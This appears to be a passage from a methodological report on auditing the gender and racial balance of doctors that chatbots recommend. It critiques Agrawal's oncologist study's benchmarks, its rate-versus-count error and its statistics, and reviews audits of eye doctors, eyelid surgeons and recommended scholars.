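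The ratio also depends on how the cities are weighted. A plain average of the three cities' shares is about 32%, which would make the ratio 1.3. But Agrawal's checks removed names from both chatbots' lists, and the cities probably didn't lose equal numbers. ChatGPT's 80 doctors and Bing's 59 may therefore need different expected shares, even though both chatbots got the same prompts. The paper doesn't break either list down by city, so readers can't make this adjustment from the published results.

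A local benchmark would probably shrink the surplus of Asian doctors, since cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Houston have large Asian populations and many Asian doctors. But it would probably widen ChatGPT's shortfall of Hispanic doctors. Hispanic people make up a much larger share of residents in Los Angeles, Houston and San Antonio than in the country as a whole, and probably a larger share of oncologists too.

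The obstacle is data. A local benchmark for race needs a doctor's specialty, location and race together, and the usual public sources each lack one of them:

- The federal registry of provider numbers, which the government updates every month, lists a clinician's name, sex, specialty and practice address. Its public file does not include race.
- The Census Bureau's American Community Survey records sex, race and Hispanic origin as people report them, and it covers metropolitan areas. But its occupation categories put oncologists together with most other physicians, and the local figures pool several years of answers.
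- The AAMC's tables by specialty give race for the country as a whole.
- The Medicare study in The ASCO Post counted oncologists county by county, but a count of doctors is not a breakdown by race.

A local benchmark for gender is easy to build from the federal registry, but one for race has to be estimated. One option is to scale the census figures. Nationally, the Black share of oncologists (about 3%) is roughly half the Black share of all physicians (5.7%), so in a metropolitan area where 12% of physicians were Black, one would expect about 6% of oncologists to be Black. This assumes that the ratio is the same everywhere, which is doubtful for a city with a big cancer centre that recruits nationally.

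The other option is to classify the race of every oncologist in the registry for that city by the same method used for the names on the list. This takes more work but is better, because any errors in the method then affect both sides of the comparison.

Location data also contain errors. According to the AAMC's *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026), the office address was missing for about 11% of active physicians in 2025, so the AAMC used the state in the physician's preferred mailing address instead. This hardly affects national shares, but it could distort the figures for metropolitan areas that cross state lines, such as New York or Philadelphia, where doctors often live in one state and work in another.

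### Rates mistaken for numbers of patients

A benchmark can also be wrong because of a simple arithmetic error. Agrawal's benchmark for the invented cancer patients, which put Native Americans at 21.2% of US cases, seems to treat rates as numbers of people. Published cancer statistics can be used to check this.

An incidence rate is the number of new cases per 100,000 people in a group. It describes risk and doesn't depend on the group's size. The table shows how rates differ from case counts, using colorectal cancer figures from the North Carolina State Center for Health Statistics' *2019-2023 North Carolina Cancer Incidence by Race and Ethnicity*, which lists both. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

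| Group | Cases | Rate per 100,000 | True share of cases | Share if rates are added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16,397 | 35.9 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Black | 4,669 | 38.4 | 20.6% | 23.8% |
| American Indian | 218 | 34.5 | 1.0% | 21.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 377 | 25.0 | 1.7% | 15.5% |
| Hispanic | 839 | 27.3 | 3.7% | 16.9% |

American Indians have nearly the same risk as White people but are a small part of the state's population. Adding up the rates treats the five groups as equal in size, so American Indians appear to be 21% of the patients when they are actually 1%.

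Agrawal's numbers fit this explanation closely. The paper describes the real national distributions as samples of 2,002 cases for all cancers, 592 for breast cancer and 530 for prostate cancer. These figures are close to the sums of the five groups' rates in the American Cancer Society's *Incidence and Mortality Rates for Selected Cancers by Race and Ethnicity, US* (2024), which are about 2,072, 585 and 541. They would be strangely small samples for the US, where more than 300,000 new cases each of breast and prostate cancer are expected in 2026.

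The individual percentages fit too. Agrawal gives Black women as 21.4% of breast cancer cases, and 21.4% of 592 is 127. The federal cancer registry programme, SEER, put the rate for Black women at 126.9 per 100,000 for 2011–2015, according to an archived breast cancer page of the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance*. For all cancers, Agrawal gives Native Americans as 21.2%, and 21.2% of 2,002 is 424. The SEER rate that AACR reports is 442.0, but it is for 2019–2023, which is later than Agrawal could have used, so a small difference is expected. This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

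Native Americans account for well under 1% of new cancer cases. AACR counts 11,740 new cases among them in 2022. The prostate cancer page of the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* lists 333,830 new prostate cancer cases in 2026, or 15.8% of all new cancer cases, which implies a total of about 2.1 million. The Native American share is therefore about 0.6%. AACR warns that cancer registries often record Native Americans as members of another group, but even if the true number were twice as high, the share would be a little over 1%.

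With the right benchmark, several of Agrawal's findings about patients change or reverse. A representative set of 100 invented patients would include fewer than one Native American on average, and more than half of such sets would include none. When Agrawal asked Bing Chat to include Native Americans, Agrawal judged that the result resembled the national distribution. If that distribution was the mistaken one, about a fifth of those patients were Native American, more than thirty times the real share. The finding that all three chatbots over-represented White breast cancer patients is equally unreliable, because adding up rates gives White women only about 23% of cases, while White people make up roughly three-quarters of all cancer patients. The surplus of Asian prostate cancer patients was probably larger than Agrawal reported, since adding up rates also inflates the expected Asian share.

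Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity, now explains this distinction on the page that Agrawal cites for breast cancer, *Race, Ethnicity and Breast Cancer Risk*. The charity notes that White women have most of the cases of triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form, although the rate among Black women is about twice as high.

The same mistake is possible with doctors, because the AAMC publishes both the number of physicians and the number per 100,000 residents. A quick way to catch it is to add up the benchmark's groups and see whether the total is a plausible number of people.

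## How are names verified, classified and tested for a gap?

Before reporting that a list under-represents Hispanic oncologists, a researcher has to decide which of the chatbot's names to count, record each doctor's race and gender, and test whether the Hispanic share differs from the benchmark by more than chance would explain. A mistake at any step can create a gap or hide one.

### Which names count

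Agrawal apparently dropped 20 of ChatGPT's 100 names and 41 of Bing's. Dropping names can distort the results if some groups are more likely than others to fail the check. For example, suppose a chatbot names 50 men and 50 women, and the check removes 10 men and 20 women. Only 43% of the remaining doctors are women, so a list that was even seems to favour men.

This could easily happen with doctors, though nobody seems to have measured how often it does. A woman who changed her surname when she married may hold a licence under one name and appear on her clinic's website under another. A specialist at a famous cancer centre has a long online profile, while a doctor in a small practice may have none.

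Software can also miss some kinds of names more often than others. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) collected 2,400 answers by asking four chatbots with web search for estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. One name-detection program failed on a third of the Dutch names in a test list but only 4% of the Baltic ones, mainly because it couldn't handle lower-case particles such as "van". A related program couldn't match any name that began with an accented capital, so it missed one salesperson in all 19 answers that named them. In an audit of oncologists, the same flaws would cause software to miss names such as de la Cruz and Álvarez more often than names such as Smith.

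The results also depend on which directory is used to check the names. Żatuchin, whose company sells measurements of this kind, first compared chatbots' answers with a list of 939 professionals found on LinkedIn. None of the Polish people on that list appeared in any answer, although the chatbots named somebody in 31% of their answers about Poland. Similarly, a researcher who checked oncologists only against the directories of large hospitals would discard many doctors in private practice.

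Careful researchers use different rules for which doctors to count. *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations* counted the gender of every real eye doctor, including those who practised more than two and a half hours' drive from the requested city. Agrawal excluded doctors in the wrong city. Agrawal's rule would have left 21 of ChatGPT's 44 eye doctors, 26 of Bing's 62 and 2 of Bard's 50, according to the eye-doctor paper's detailed counts. The two studies' percentages therefore describe different kinds of list.

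When a paper doesn't describe the dropped names, readers can work out worst-case bounds. If k of the n doctors kept belong to a group and the researcher dropped d names, the group's share of all the names shown lies between k ÷ (n + d) and (k + d) ÷ (n + d). None of the 80 doctors kept from ChatGPT's list was Black, and 20 names were dropped, so Black doctors could have made up 0% to 20% of the names shown. For Bing, with one Black doctor among the 59 kept and 41 names dropped, the range is 1% to 42%.

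The 20 missing names are unlikely to all belong to Black doctors, and the bounds only show the range that the published numbers allow. A record of why each name failed would narrow that range a great deal, because institutions and fabricated names have no race and could be excluded. If 8 of the 20 were of those kinds, the upper bound would be 12 out of 92 real people, or 13%. The researcher could then look up the remaining 12 people, which would remove most of the uncertainty. The eye-doctor study did record reasons. Of its 240 suggestions, 84 were not eye doctors, but only 14 of those did not exist. Another nine had died.

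### Assigning race and gender

Agrawal, the paper's only author, looked up each doctor on clinic and hospital pages to determine race and gender, and describes no second coder. Asking the doctors themselves would be better, and a researcher could write to all 80, though some would not reply.

Such pages usually make gender clear, since they often show a photograph and a biography with pronouns, but race is harder to determine. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* describes a large US health survey in which observers' judgements matched people's own answers for 98% of White participants and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* cites a comparison of two sets of veterans' records, which agreed for over 90% of Black and White people,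 65–85% of Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander people, and 23% of Native Americans. Neither comparison was about doctors, but they suggest that a count of Black oncologists from photographs is more reliable than a count of Hispanic oncologists, who can be of any race and whom a coder may identify mostly by surname.

A second coder helps to catch carelessness. The eye-doctor study used two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, which examined AI-generated pictures of critical care doctors, used two reviewers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

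kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement can be very high when a group is small. Two coders who each labelled a random 3% of doctors as Black would agree on about 94% of the doctors, but their kappa would be zero. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, because two people can form the same wrong impression of a photograph.

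To classify thousands of names, researchers usually use software that infers gender from first names. It works well for most Western names. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) tested such software on 32,968 cancer-trial authors, about the closest group to oncologists in any published test. The two commercial services were right for about 96% of authors, and both mistook women for men more often than men for women (3.2% against 1.9% for Genderize). Accuracy was below 82% for authors in South Korea, China, Singapore and Taiwan.

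Tests on other populations also show higher error rates for Asian names. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested services on marathon runners who had stated their own gender. The best service, NamSor, failed on 12.8% of runners from Asia and 0.4% of those from Europe. In an earlier test on 6,131 doctors in Switzerland, its error rate was 2%. *What's in a Name?*, a post about a survey of 19,924 social scientists, reports an error rate of 43% for Chinese women. American doctors of Asian descent often have Western first names, so tools probably misclassify them less often. But Asian doctors were overrepresented in ChatGPT's list of oncologists, and a tool that misclassified some of the women among them as men would understate the list's share of women.

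### Inferring race from a name

The standard method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of the place where a person lives, multiplies each group's share by how common the surname is in that group, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The racial mix assumed at the start strongly affects how doctors' names are classified. Suppose that 1% of Asian people and 0.1% of everyone else have the surname Lee. In a neighbourhood that is 3% Asian, a person called Lee has a 24% chance of being Asian. If 25% of oncologists are Asian, an oncologist called Lee has a 77% chance. BISG normally uses the racial mix of residents, so it would miss many Asian doctors. Using the profession's mix would fix that, but it would also move the estimate for every uncertain name towards the benchmark, which could hide the gap the audit is meant to detect.

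*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared BISG with language models on voters who had stated their own race. The table shows the share of each group that two of the methods classified correctly.

| Group | BISG, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | Gemini 3 Flash, Florida | Gemini 3 Flash, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 85.0% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
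| Black | 48.8% | 53.1% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 77.0% | 92.3% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 60.5% | 72.8% | 84.5% |

BISG missed about half of Black voters because many Black and White Americans share the same surnames. Gemini did much better, partly because its input also included first names. Its accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 75.7% to 81.3% over six versions in one Florida sample.

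Black doctors are probably harder to recognise than these averages suggest. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that BISG is most likely to misclassify minorities as White in wealthy, highly educated areas. Dasanaike found the same pattern in North Carolina, where BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. In the survey of social scientists, name-based tools misclassified 80% of Black people from highly educated families. There seems to be no published error rate for doctors' race, but oncologists are well paid and highly educated, so BISG could easily miss most Black oncologists.

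Photographs can make classification more accurate. *Measuring Descriptive Representation at Scale* (Lee and Velez, 2025) combined them with names to classify local officials. Dasanaike reports that this method was 88.8% accurate, compared with 84.5% for BISG alone. Gemini reached 90.4% on a sample of the same officials, using only a full name and a city. But about 65% of the officials were White, and White people are the easiest group to classify, so these figures may be a poor guide to accuracy for Black or Asian doctors.

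BISG produces probabilities, and many researchers then give each person the most likely label. This is a mistake if the goal is to measure a group's share. Imagine 100 doctors with a surname whose bearers are 60% White and 40% Black. Giving each doctor the most likely label counts all 100 as White, while adding up the probabilities gives 40 Black doctors. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, measured this error among Florida voters. Using the most likely labels overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated both shares, by 1.4 and 0.8 points respectively. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, similarly found that assigning a race once its probability passes a threshold undercounts Black scientific authors and overcounts White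 ones.

Chasalow and colleagues' method for comparing groups using probabilities assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, a person's name does not affect the outcome. That may not be true of a chatbot. If it favoured Black doctors with distinctively Black names over Black doctors called Smith, the estimate would be inaccurate.

A study of name-signalled race should record which race people infer from each name, rather than the doctor's self-reported race. Researchers need the doctors' actual race when they study which doctors gain patients.

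### Why errors hit small groups hardest

A group's measured share mixes the members whom a method recognises with outsiders whom it labels as members by mistake:

measured share = true share × proportion of members recognised + (1 − true share) × proportion of others misassigned

If a group makes up 3% of a list, and a method recognises 90% of its members but wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to it, the measured share is 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.6%. That is about one and a half times the true share, and 42% of the doctors labelled as members don't belong to the group. Even a low error rate produces many false members because it applies to the other 97% of the list. For a group with a true share of 0.3%, the same method would give 2.3%, more than seven times the true share.

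Genderize's errors have little effect on the measured share of women because women are a large group. If 32% of a list were women and Genderize made the errors that VanHelene and colleagues found, the measured share would be 32.3%.

Classifying the list and the benchmark by the same method doesn't cancel the errors. Suppose a group's true share is 3% of the benchmark and 1.5% of the list, a representation ratio of 0.5. The method above would measure 4.6% and 3.3%, a ratio of 0.72. Random mistakes add a similar percentage of false members to both, which makes the two shares look more alike.

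If a researcher knows both error rates, the formula can run backwards:

true share = (measured share − proportion of others misassigned) ÷ (proportion of members recognised − proportion of others misassigned)

The error rates used to correct an estimate have to come from people similar to those on the list. Correcting a list of oncologists with error rates for Florida voters could make the estimate worse. Correction may not help much for the smallest groups, since *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which existing datasets had misclassified over 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native.

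### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Once every doctor has a label, the usual test is the z test for a proportion. It divides the difference between the list's share, p, and the benchmark, p₀, by the typical size of a chance difference in a list of n names:

z = (p − p₀) ÷ √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n)

A z-score above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level. For a list of 80 doctors with no Hispanic doctors and a benchmark of 5.8%, z is −2.2 and the p-value is about 0.03. Agrawal used a version of the test that also allows for chance variation in the national figures, but those figures covered so many oncologists that this makes almost no difference.

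The z test assumes that chance differences follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a fair list would contain only a few members of the group. The exact binomial test instead calculates the p-value directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. For the Hispanic example, it gives a p-value of about 0.015, so the z test understated the evidence. With even smaller groups, the z test can overstate the evidence.

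The exact probability is simple to calculate when a list contains nobody from a group. If 3% of oncologists are Black, each oncologist drawn at random has a 97% chance of not being Black, so a random list of 80 has a 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%, chance of including no Black doctors. Because zero is the lowest possible count, Agrawal's 80 names could not have shown a significant shortage of Black oncologists at that benchmark. A list would need at least 99 names for the probability of a zero count to fall below 5%.

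Finding no Black oncologists among 80 names is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 3.7%, the one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/80). The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of names, gives nearly the same answer. A sample of 80 names is therefore too small to distinguish whether ChatGPT was naming Black oncologists at the rate of the profession or hardly ever.

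Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. The table assumes the usual target of 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. It uses the published shares for oncologists, the newest of which for Black doctors is 3%, from 2020.

| Benchmark share | Expected in a fair list of 80 | Chance of none in 80 | Names needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
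| 2.3% (Black, about 2016–17) | 1.8 | 16% | about 1,110 |
| 3% (Black, 2020) | 2.4 | 9% | about 850 |
| 4.7% (Hispanic, 2019–20) | 3.8 | 2% | about 530 |
| 36% (women, to 2023) | 29 | almost zero | about 50 |

An audit of a few hundred names can therefore detect a gap for women but not for Black doctors. Żatuchin's study was also limited by its sample. Only 26 people from the LinkedIn list appeared in the answers, so the study could reliably detect only a demographic gap of about 25 percentage points or more, and the paper reports no demographic result. Leaving the result out is better than reporting "no significant difference", which readers tend to take as evidence that there is no gap.

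### Names that are not independent

All of these calculations treat each name as a separate draw. But a chatbot may take eight names for Phoenix from one hospital's staff page, and if that hospital employs few women, all eight names reflect the same fact. The design effect measures how much information a sample loses in this way:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of names per city, and ρ (rho) is how strongly names from the same city resemble each other, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With eight names per city and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.35, so 80 names carry as much information as about 59 independent ones.

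Nobody seems to have published ρ for race or gender in physician lists. The closest measurement is Żatuchin's ρ for whether an answer named any individual, which was 0.258. With 20 answers to each prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Race may cluster less than that outcome, but if its ρ were also 0.258, Agrawal's 80 names would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

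Clustering matters most for the surplus of Asian doctors. A p-value of exactly 0.01 would become 0.03 with a design effect of 1.35, and 0.12 with a ρ as high as Żatuchin's. Agrawal reports only that the p-value was below 0.01, so it is unclear whether the surplus would remain statistically significant. Comparing each city's names with that city's own oncologists would remove some of the clustering, since part of the resemblance among names comes from the local mix of doctors.

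Chatbots vary their answers, so a single list is only one sample of what a patient might see. Agrawal seems to have used one list per city. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), an audit of the scholars whom chatbots recommend, repeated each request three times at different hours. Żatuchin used five repeats and cites earlier work in which results became reasonably stable at about eight. But repeating a request does not necessarily add doctors to the sample. If ten requests about Houston return the same ten oncologists, the sample still contains ten doctors, not 100. In Żatuchin's data, two people accounted for nearly all the named insurance experts in Ireland. Similarly, one Black oncologist who appeared in every answer about Chicago could make a chatbot seem fair to Black doctors everywhere.

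A cluster bootstrap handles both problems. The researcher resamples whole cities at random, with replacement, recalculates the share, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the margin of error. When Żatuchin resampled single answers instead of whole prompts, the margins were about a third too narrow.

Comparing chatbots requires a different test. If ChatGPT and Bing answer the same prompts about the same cities, local differences affect both and largely cancel out. The researcher can shuffle the chatbot labels within each city many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

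### Many tests and missing differences

With ten independent tests and no real gaps, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40%. Holm's method, which Żatuchin used, controls this chance by ranking the p-values. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 10, the next below 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on until one fails.

If Holm's method were applied to Agrawal's ten or so comparisons, at most one of the three racial differences in ChatGPT's list would remain significant, even before allowing for clustering. According to the paper's significance markings, the p-values for the shortfalls of White and Hispanic doctors are between 0.01 and 0.05, so neither would pass. The surplus of Asian doctors would pass only if its p-value was below 0.005.

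The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of equality. *Who Gets Recommended?* found that the gender mix of recommended scholars did not differ significantly from the real one, and so rejected the hypothesis that chatbots favour male scholars. That result shows only that the audit did not detect a difference. To support a claim of equal treatment, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest gap that is too small to matter, then show that the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit. Gillani and Baig set the limit at 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Showing that a list's share of women is within 1.5 points of a 32% benchmark would take more than 2,600 independent names, even if the observed share were exactly 32%.

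### Weighting by position

A plain count gives the tenth name on a list the same weight as the first, although many patients probably call the first doctor and never reach the tenth. Gillani and Baig found that models also favour the doctor listed first. A position-weighted share gives each name a weight that falls with its rank, then divides the group's total weight by the list's total weight.

One option is to weight each name by 1 ÷ rank. Search engine researchers often use 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), which falls more slowly with rank. The table applies both weights to a list of ten names that includes two women.

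| Where the two women appear | Plain share | Weight 1 ÷ rank | Weight 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| 9th and 10th | 20% | 7% | 13% |

The choice of weights makes a big difference to the result, and there seems to be no published data on how far down a chatbot's list patients read. Researchers should therefore report the unweighted share first and choose the weights before seeing the data. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. With weights of 1 ÷ rank, ten names carry about as much information as five and a half equally weighted ones. To test order separately, researchers can shuffle the doctors within each list and check whether the women's real positions are further down than their shuffled ones.

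### How to run an adequate audit

1. Fix the groups, benchmark, prompts, tests and smallest gap that matters before collecting any data, and publish the plan.

2. Work out how many names the question needs. To detect a halving from 3% with a design effect of 1.35, an audit needs about 1,150 verified names, or eight from each of about 145 cities. To detect a fall in the share of women from 36% to 26%, about 230 names from 29 cities are enough. If the larger audit is too expensive, leave out the test for Black doctors and say why.

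3. Use the chatbots that patients use, with several natural wordings, and record the date, the model version and whether each answer drew on a web search. Żatuchin had to repeat 600 requests because the connection to OpenAI's model turned out not to support searching. Even after the fix, 23% of that model's answers cited no source.

4. Ask each question in a fresh conversation at least five times, and preferably eight. Save the full answers, including refusals and the order of the names.

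5. Have a person check every name against the federal registry and state licence records, using a written rule for nearby cities and changed surnames. Software alone is risky: Żatuchin's final program was right about 97% of the names it flagged, but it found only 62% of a set that it should have caught.

6. Record why each excluded name failed, and look up the race and gender of those that belong to real doctors. Report shares both for the doctors a patient could actually visit and for all the real people named, with worst-case bounds for anyone still unknown.

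7. Ask the doctors how they identify. For those who don't answer, use two coders who don't know which chatbot produced each name, and measure their accuracy against the doctors who did. Classify a sample of the benchmark in the same way, mixed in with the list so that the coders can't tell which is which.

8. Calculate the representation ratio against local oncologists, with a margin of error that treats each city as a cluster. Use exact tests for small groups and correct for the number of tests.

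9. Publish the prompts, the code and the counts for each city, including results that were not significant. Keep the doctors' names out of the public files, since a table of named people and their presumed race could harm them and will contain mistakes.

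## Do lists in other specialties lean the same way?

Lists of doctors in other specialties lean in different directions on gender, and researchers have hardly measured race. Two studies from April 2023 counted the women among the real eye doctors and eyelid surgeons that chatbots named. One chatbot named almost no women, while another named a higher share of women than the specialty has. Chatbots have more consistently preferred doctors who work at universities. Audits of recommended scholars, with much larger samples, found a similar preference for prominent people but no consistent skew by race.

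### Eye doctors and eyelid surgeons

For *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) on 11 April 2023 for "four good ophthalmologists", doctors who treat eye disease, often with surgery, in each of the 20 most populous US cities. On 29 and 30 April, a team that included several of the same researchers asked the three chatbots for eyelid surgeons in those cities for *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*.

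The benchmark for the eye doctors was the share of women among practising US ophthalmologists, and for the eyelid surgeons it was the share of women in the main US society for that specialty. The ratios and the pooled figure for eye doctors are calculated from the published counts.

| Chatbot | Women among eye doctors | Ratio | Women among eyelid surgeons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 1.09 | 20 of 127 (15.7%) | 0.61 |
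| Bing | 1 of 62 (1.6%) | 0.06 | 27 of 91 (29.7%) | 1.15 |
| Bard | 4 of 50 (8.0%) | 0.29 | 82 of 247 (33.2%) | 1.29 |
| All three | 18 of 156 (11.5%) | 0.42 | 129 of 465 (27.7%) | 1.08 |
| Benchmark | 27.2% | 1 | 25.8% | 1 |

Bing's list of ophthalmologists is strong evidence of a gender gap. A random choice of 62 ophthalmologists would include about 17 women, and the chance of getting one or none is about 1 in 15 million. Even if clustering by city meant that the 62 names counted as only 40 independent ones, the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. The evidence for each of Agrawal's findings about oncologists is much weaker.

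But the chatbots' ranking by share of women changed in less than three weeks. ChatGPT had the highest share among eye doctors and the lowest among eyelid surgeons. Bing went from almost no women to slightly more than the benchmark, and Bard went from far below the benchmark to significantly above it. The increases for Bing and Bard are much too large to be chance, while the decrease for ChatGPT is only just significant.

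The cause of the changes is unclear because the two studies differed in specialty, prompt wording and which doctors they counted. Only the eyelid-surgeon study excluded doctors in the wrong city. The companies may also have updated the chatbots between the studies. A chatbot's results in one specialty therefore don't reliably predict its results in another. Agrawal's results for women oncologists resemble those for eye doctors but not those for eyelid surgeons.

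The eyelid-surgeon study also shows that an average can hide differences between chatbots. Across the three chatbots, 27.7% of the surgeons were women, which was not significantly different from the benchmark. But ChatGPT named about 13 fewer women than expected from the benchmark, and Bard named about 18 more. Bard also had the most weight in the average because it supplied more than half of the names. A patient usually asks one chatbot, so researchers should report each chatbot's results separately.

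The gaps for ChatGPT and Bard are less certain than their p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 suggest. The researchers asked three differently worded questions about each city and counted a surgeon again each time a chatbot repeated the name. If every surgeon had appeared in the answers to all three questions, the sample would contain only a third as many surgeons, and neither gap would be significant. The difference between the two chatbots would still be narrowly significant (p ≈ 0.04).

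ChatGPT's low share of women could also reflect the kinds of surgeons it named. Only 36% of them were specialists in eyelid surgery, compared with 77% of Bard's. Most of the others were general plastic surgeons or ear, nose and throat surgeons. The benchmark describes a society of eyelid specialists, so it is a poor comparison for a list of mostly other surgeons. The paper does not break down gender by specialty for each chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT named too few women among the eyelid specialists.

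### How the wording changed the names

The eyelid-surgeon study used three differently worded questions about the same operation. Two included technical names for the specialty, and the other used the phrase "a doctor who does eyelid lifts", which is closer to how a patient might ask.

| Request | Eyelid specialists | General plastic surgeons | Ear, nose and throat surgeons | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
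| "Oculoplastic surgeon" | 74.7% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 31.3% |
| "Oculofacial plastic surgeon" | 72.1% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| "Doctor who does eyelid lifts" | 46.6% | 29.2% | 14.9% | 24.2% |

The everyday wording clearly changed which specialties the chatbots named, which was not necessarily a mistake, since general plastic surgeons also lift eyelids. It also produced the lowest share of women, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16 against "oculoplastic surgeon", even counting each repeated name as a new one).

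When the researchers asked simply for "a plastic surgeon", 90.9% of the 204 people the chatbots named were general plastic surgeons. The chatbots may have done better here because the specialty is larger and its name is more familiar.

The same thing could happen with cancer doctors. A request for "a doctor who treats breast cancer" could produce surgeons and radiation oncologists as well as medical oncologists, and these fields have different proportions of women. Comparing such a list with medical oncologists alone could show a gender gap that came only from the mix of specialties. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the doctors in each specialty with that specialty's benchmark.

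Wording can also affect how many names a researcher can count. Bing recommended 91 individual eyelid surgeons and 72 group practices, while the other two chatbots recommended no group practices. A practice has no gender, so the figure of 29.7% women covers only the individual surgeons, who made up a little over half of Bing's recommendations.

### A preference for academic doctors

About half or more of the ophthalmologists each chatbot named worked at least part-time in academic medicine, compared with 17% of ophthalmologists nationally. Of these academic doctors, 20 of Bard's 29 and 10 of ChatGPT's 22 were full professors.

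The eye-doctor study contradicts itself on some of these figures. The text gives the academic share as 58% for ChatGPT and 50% for Bard, but a table reverses them. The counts support the table, with 22 of ChatGPT's 44 doctors (50%) and 29 of Bard's 50 (58%) in academic practice. Both the text and the table give 53.2% for Bing, but Bing named only 62 ophthalmologists and the counts by practice type add up to 72. If the count of 38 purely private doctors is correct, at most 39% of Bing's doctors were academics, and 39% would still be more than double the national share.

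The paper also gives two error rates for Bard, 62.5% and 97.5%. The higher rate matches the detailed counts, in which 78 of Bard's 80 suggestions were not ophthalmologists or practised too far away. The lower rate equals the share of Bard's suggestions that were ophthalmologists, so it may be a copying mistake. The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy among the chatbots, but 78 errors would make Bard clearly the worst. None of these discrepancies affects the counts of women.

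The 17% is also a national figure, and big cities have more medical schools and teaching hospitals. But a local benchmark would have to be around 50% to remove the gap, which seems unlikely for eye doctors.

A preference for academics does not explain why Bing and Bard named so few women. According to the eye-doctor study, women make up 42.5% of clinical faculty in academic eye departments, more than their share of all ophthalmologists. They make up 24% of full professors. If Bard had named 50 full professors, about 12 would have been women, but it named only four women. In a specialty with very few women professors, the same preference could have a much larger effect.

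The preference might benefit some patients. The eye-doctor study cites research on 11.8 million hospitalisations that found lower death rates at academic medical centres than at other hospitals. But that research covered people ill enough to be in hospital, so it is weak evidence about who is the best doctor for a routine eye operation or for chemotherapy at a local clinic.

A later test with knee-replacement surgeons suggests that chatbots lean towards established doctors more generally. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, tended to name surgeons who had practised in the area for a long time. Of 74 recommendations, 49 were for surgeons who regularly replaced knees and still worked nearby. This was true of all 24 recommendations in New York, but only half of the 50 in Chicago and two smaller cities. The researchers did not count women or record race.

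No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published counts by gender or race of the real doctors that chatbots recommend. The evidence on gender in physician lists therefore comes from chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and Agrawal's study appears to be the only one to measure race.

### What lists of scholars add

Researchers have studied how models recommend scholars much more thoroughly than how they recommend doctors. The tasks are similar because both require a model to name real people in a field, and publication databases provide a ready benchmark for scholars. But scholars leave a long public record of papers, and someone looking for a physics expert rarely needs one nearby. These studies are therefore better evidence of how models choose names in general than of which doctors they will recommend to a patient.

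Three of the audits form a series titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six models to list physicists three times a day for a month, starting in December 2024. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma and Mixtral, which anyone can download, and they answered without searching the web. The requests included ones for the five or 100 most influential physicists, experts in a particular subfield, and researchers early or late in their careers. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) repeated the tasks with 22 models a year later, and Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 requests to 43 models, covering six disciplines from biology to sociology.

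*Who Gets Recommended?*, a separate and smaller audit, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. All four audits inferred gender and race from names.

| Audit | Models | Benchmark | Women | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barolo and colleagues | 6 | Authors in American Physical Society journals | Slightly over-represented on average | Too few Asian scholars, too many White ones |
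| Espín-Noboa and Méndez | 22 | The same authors | Score without a direction | Score without a direction |
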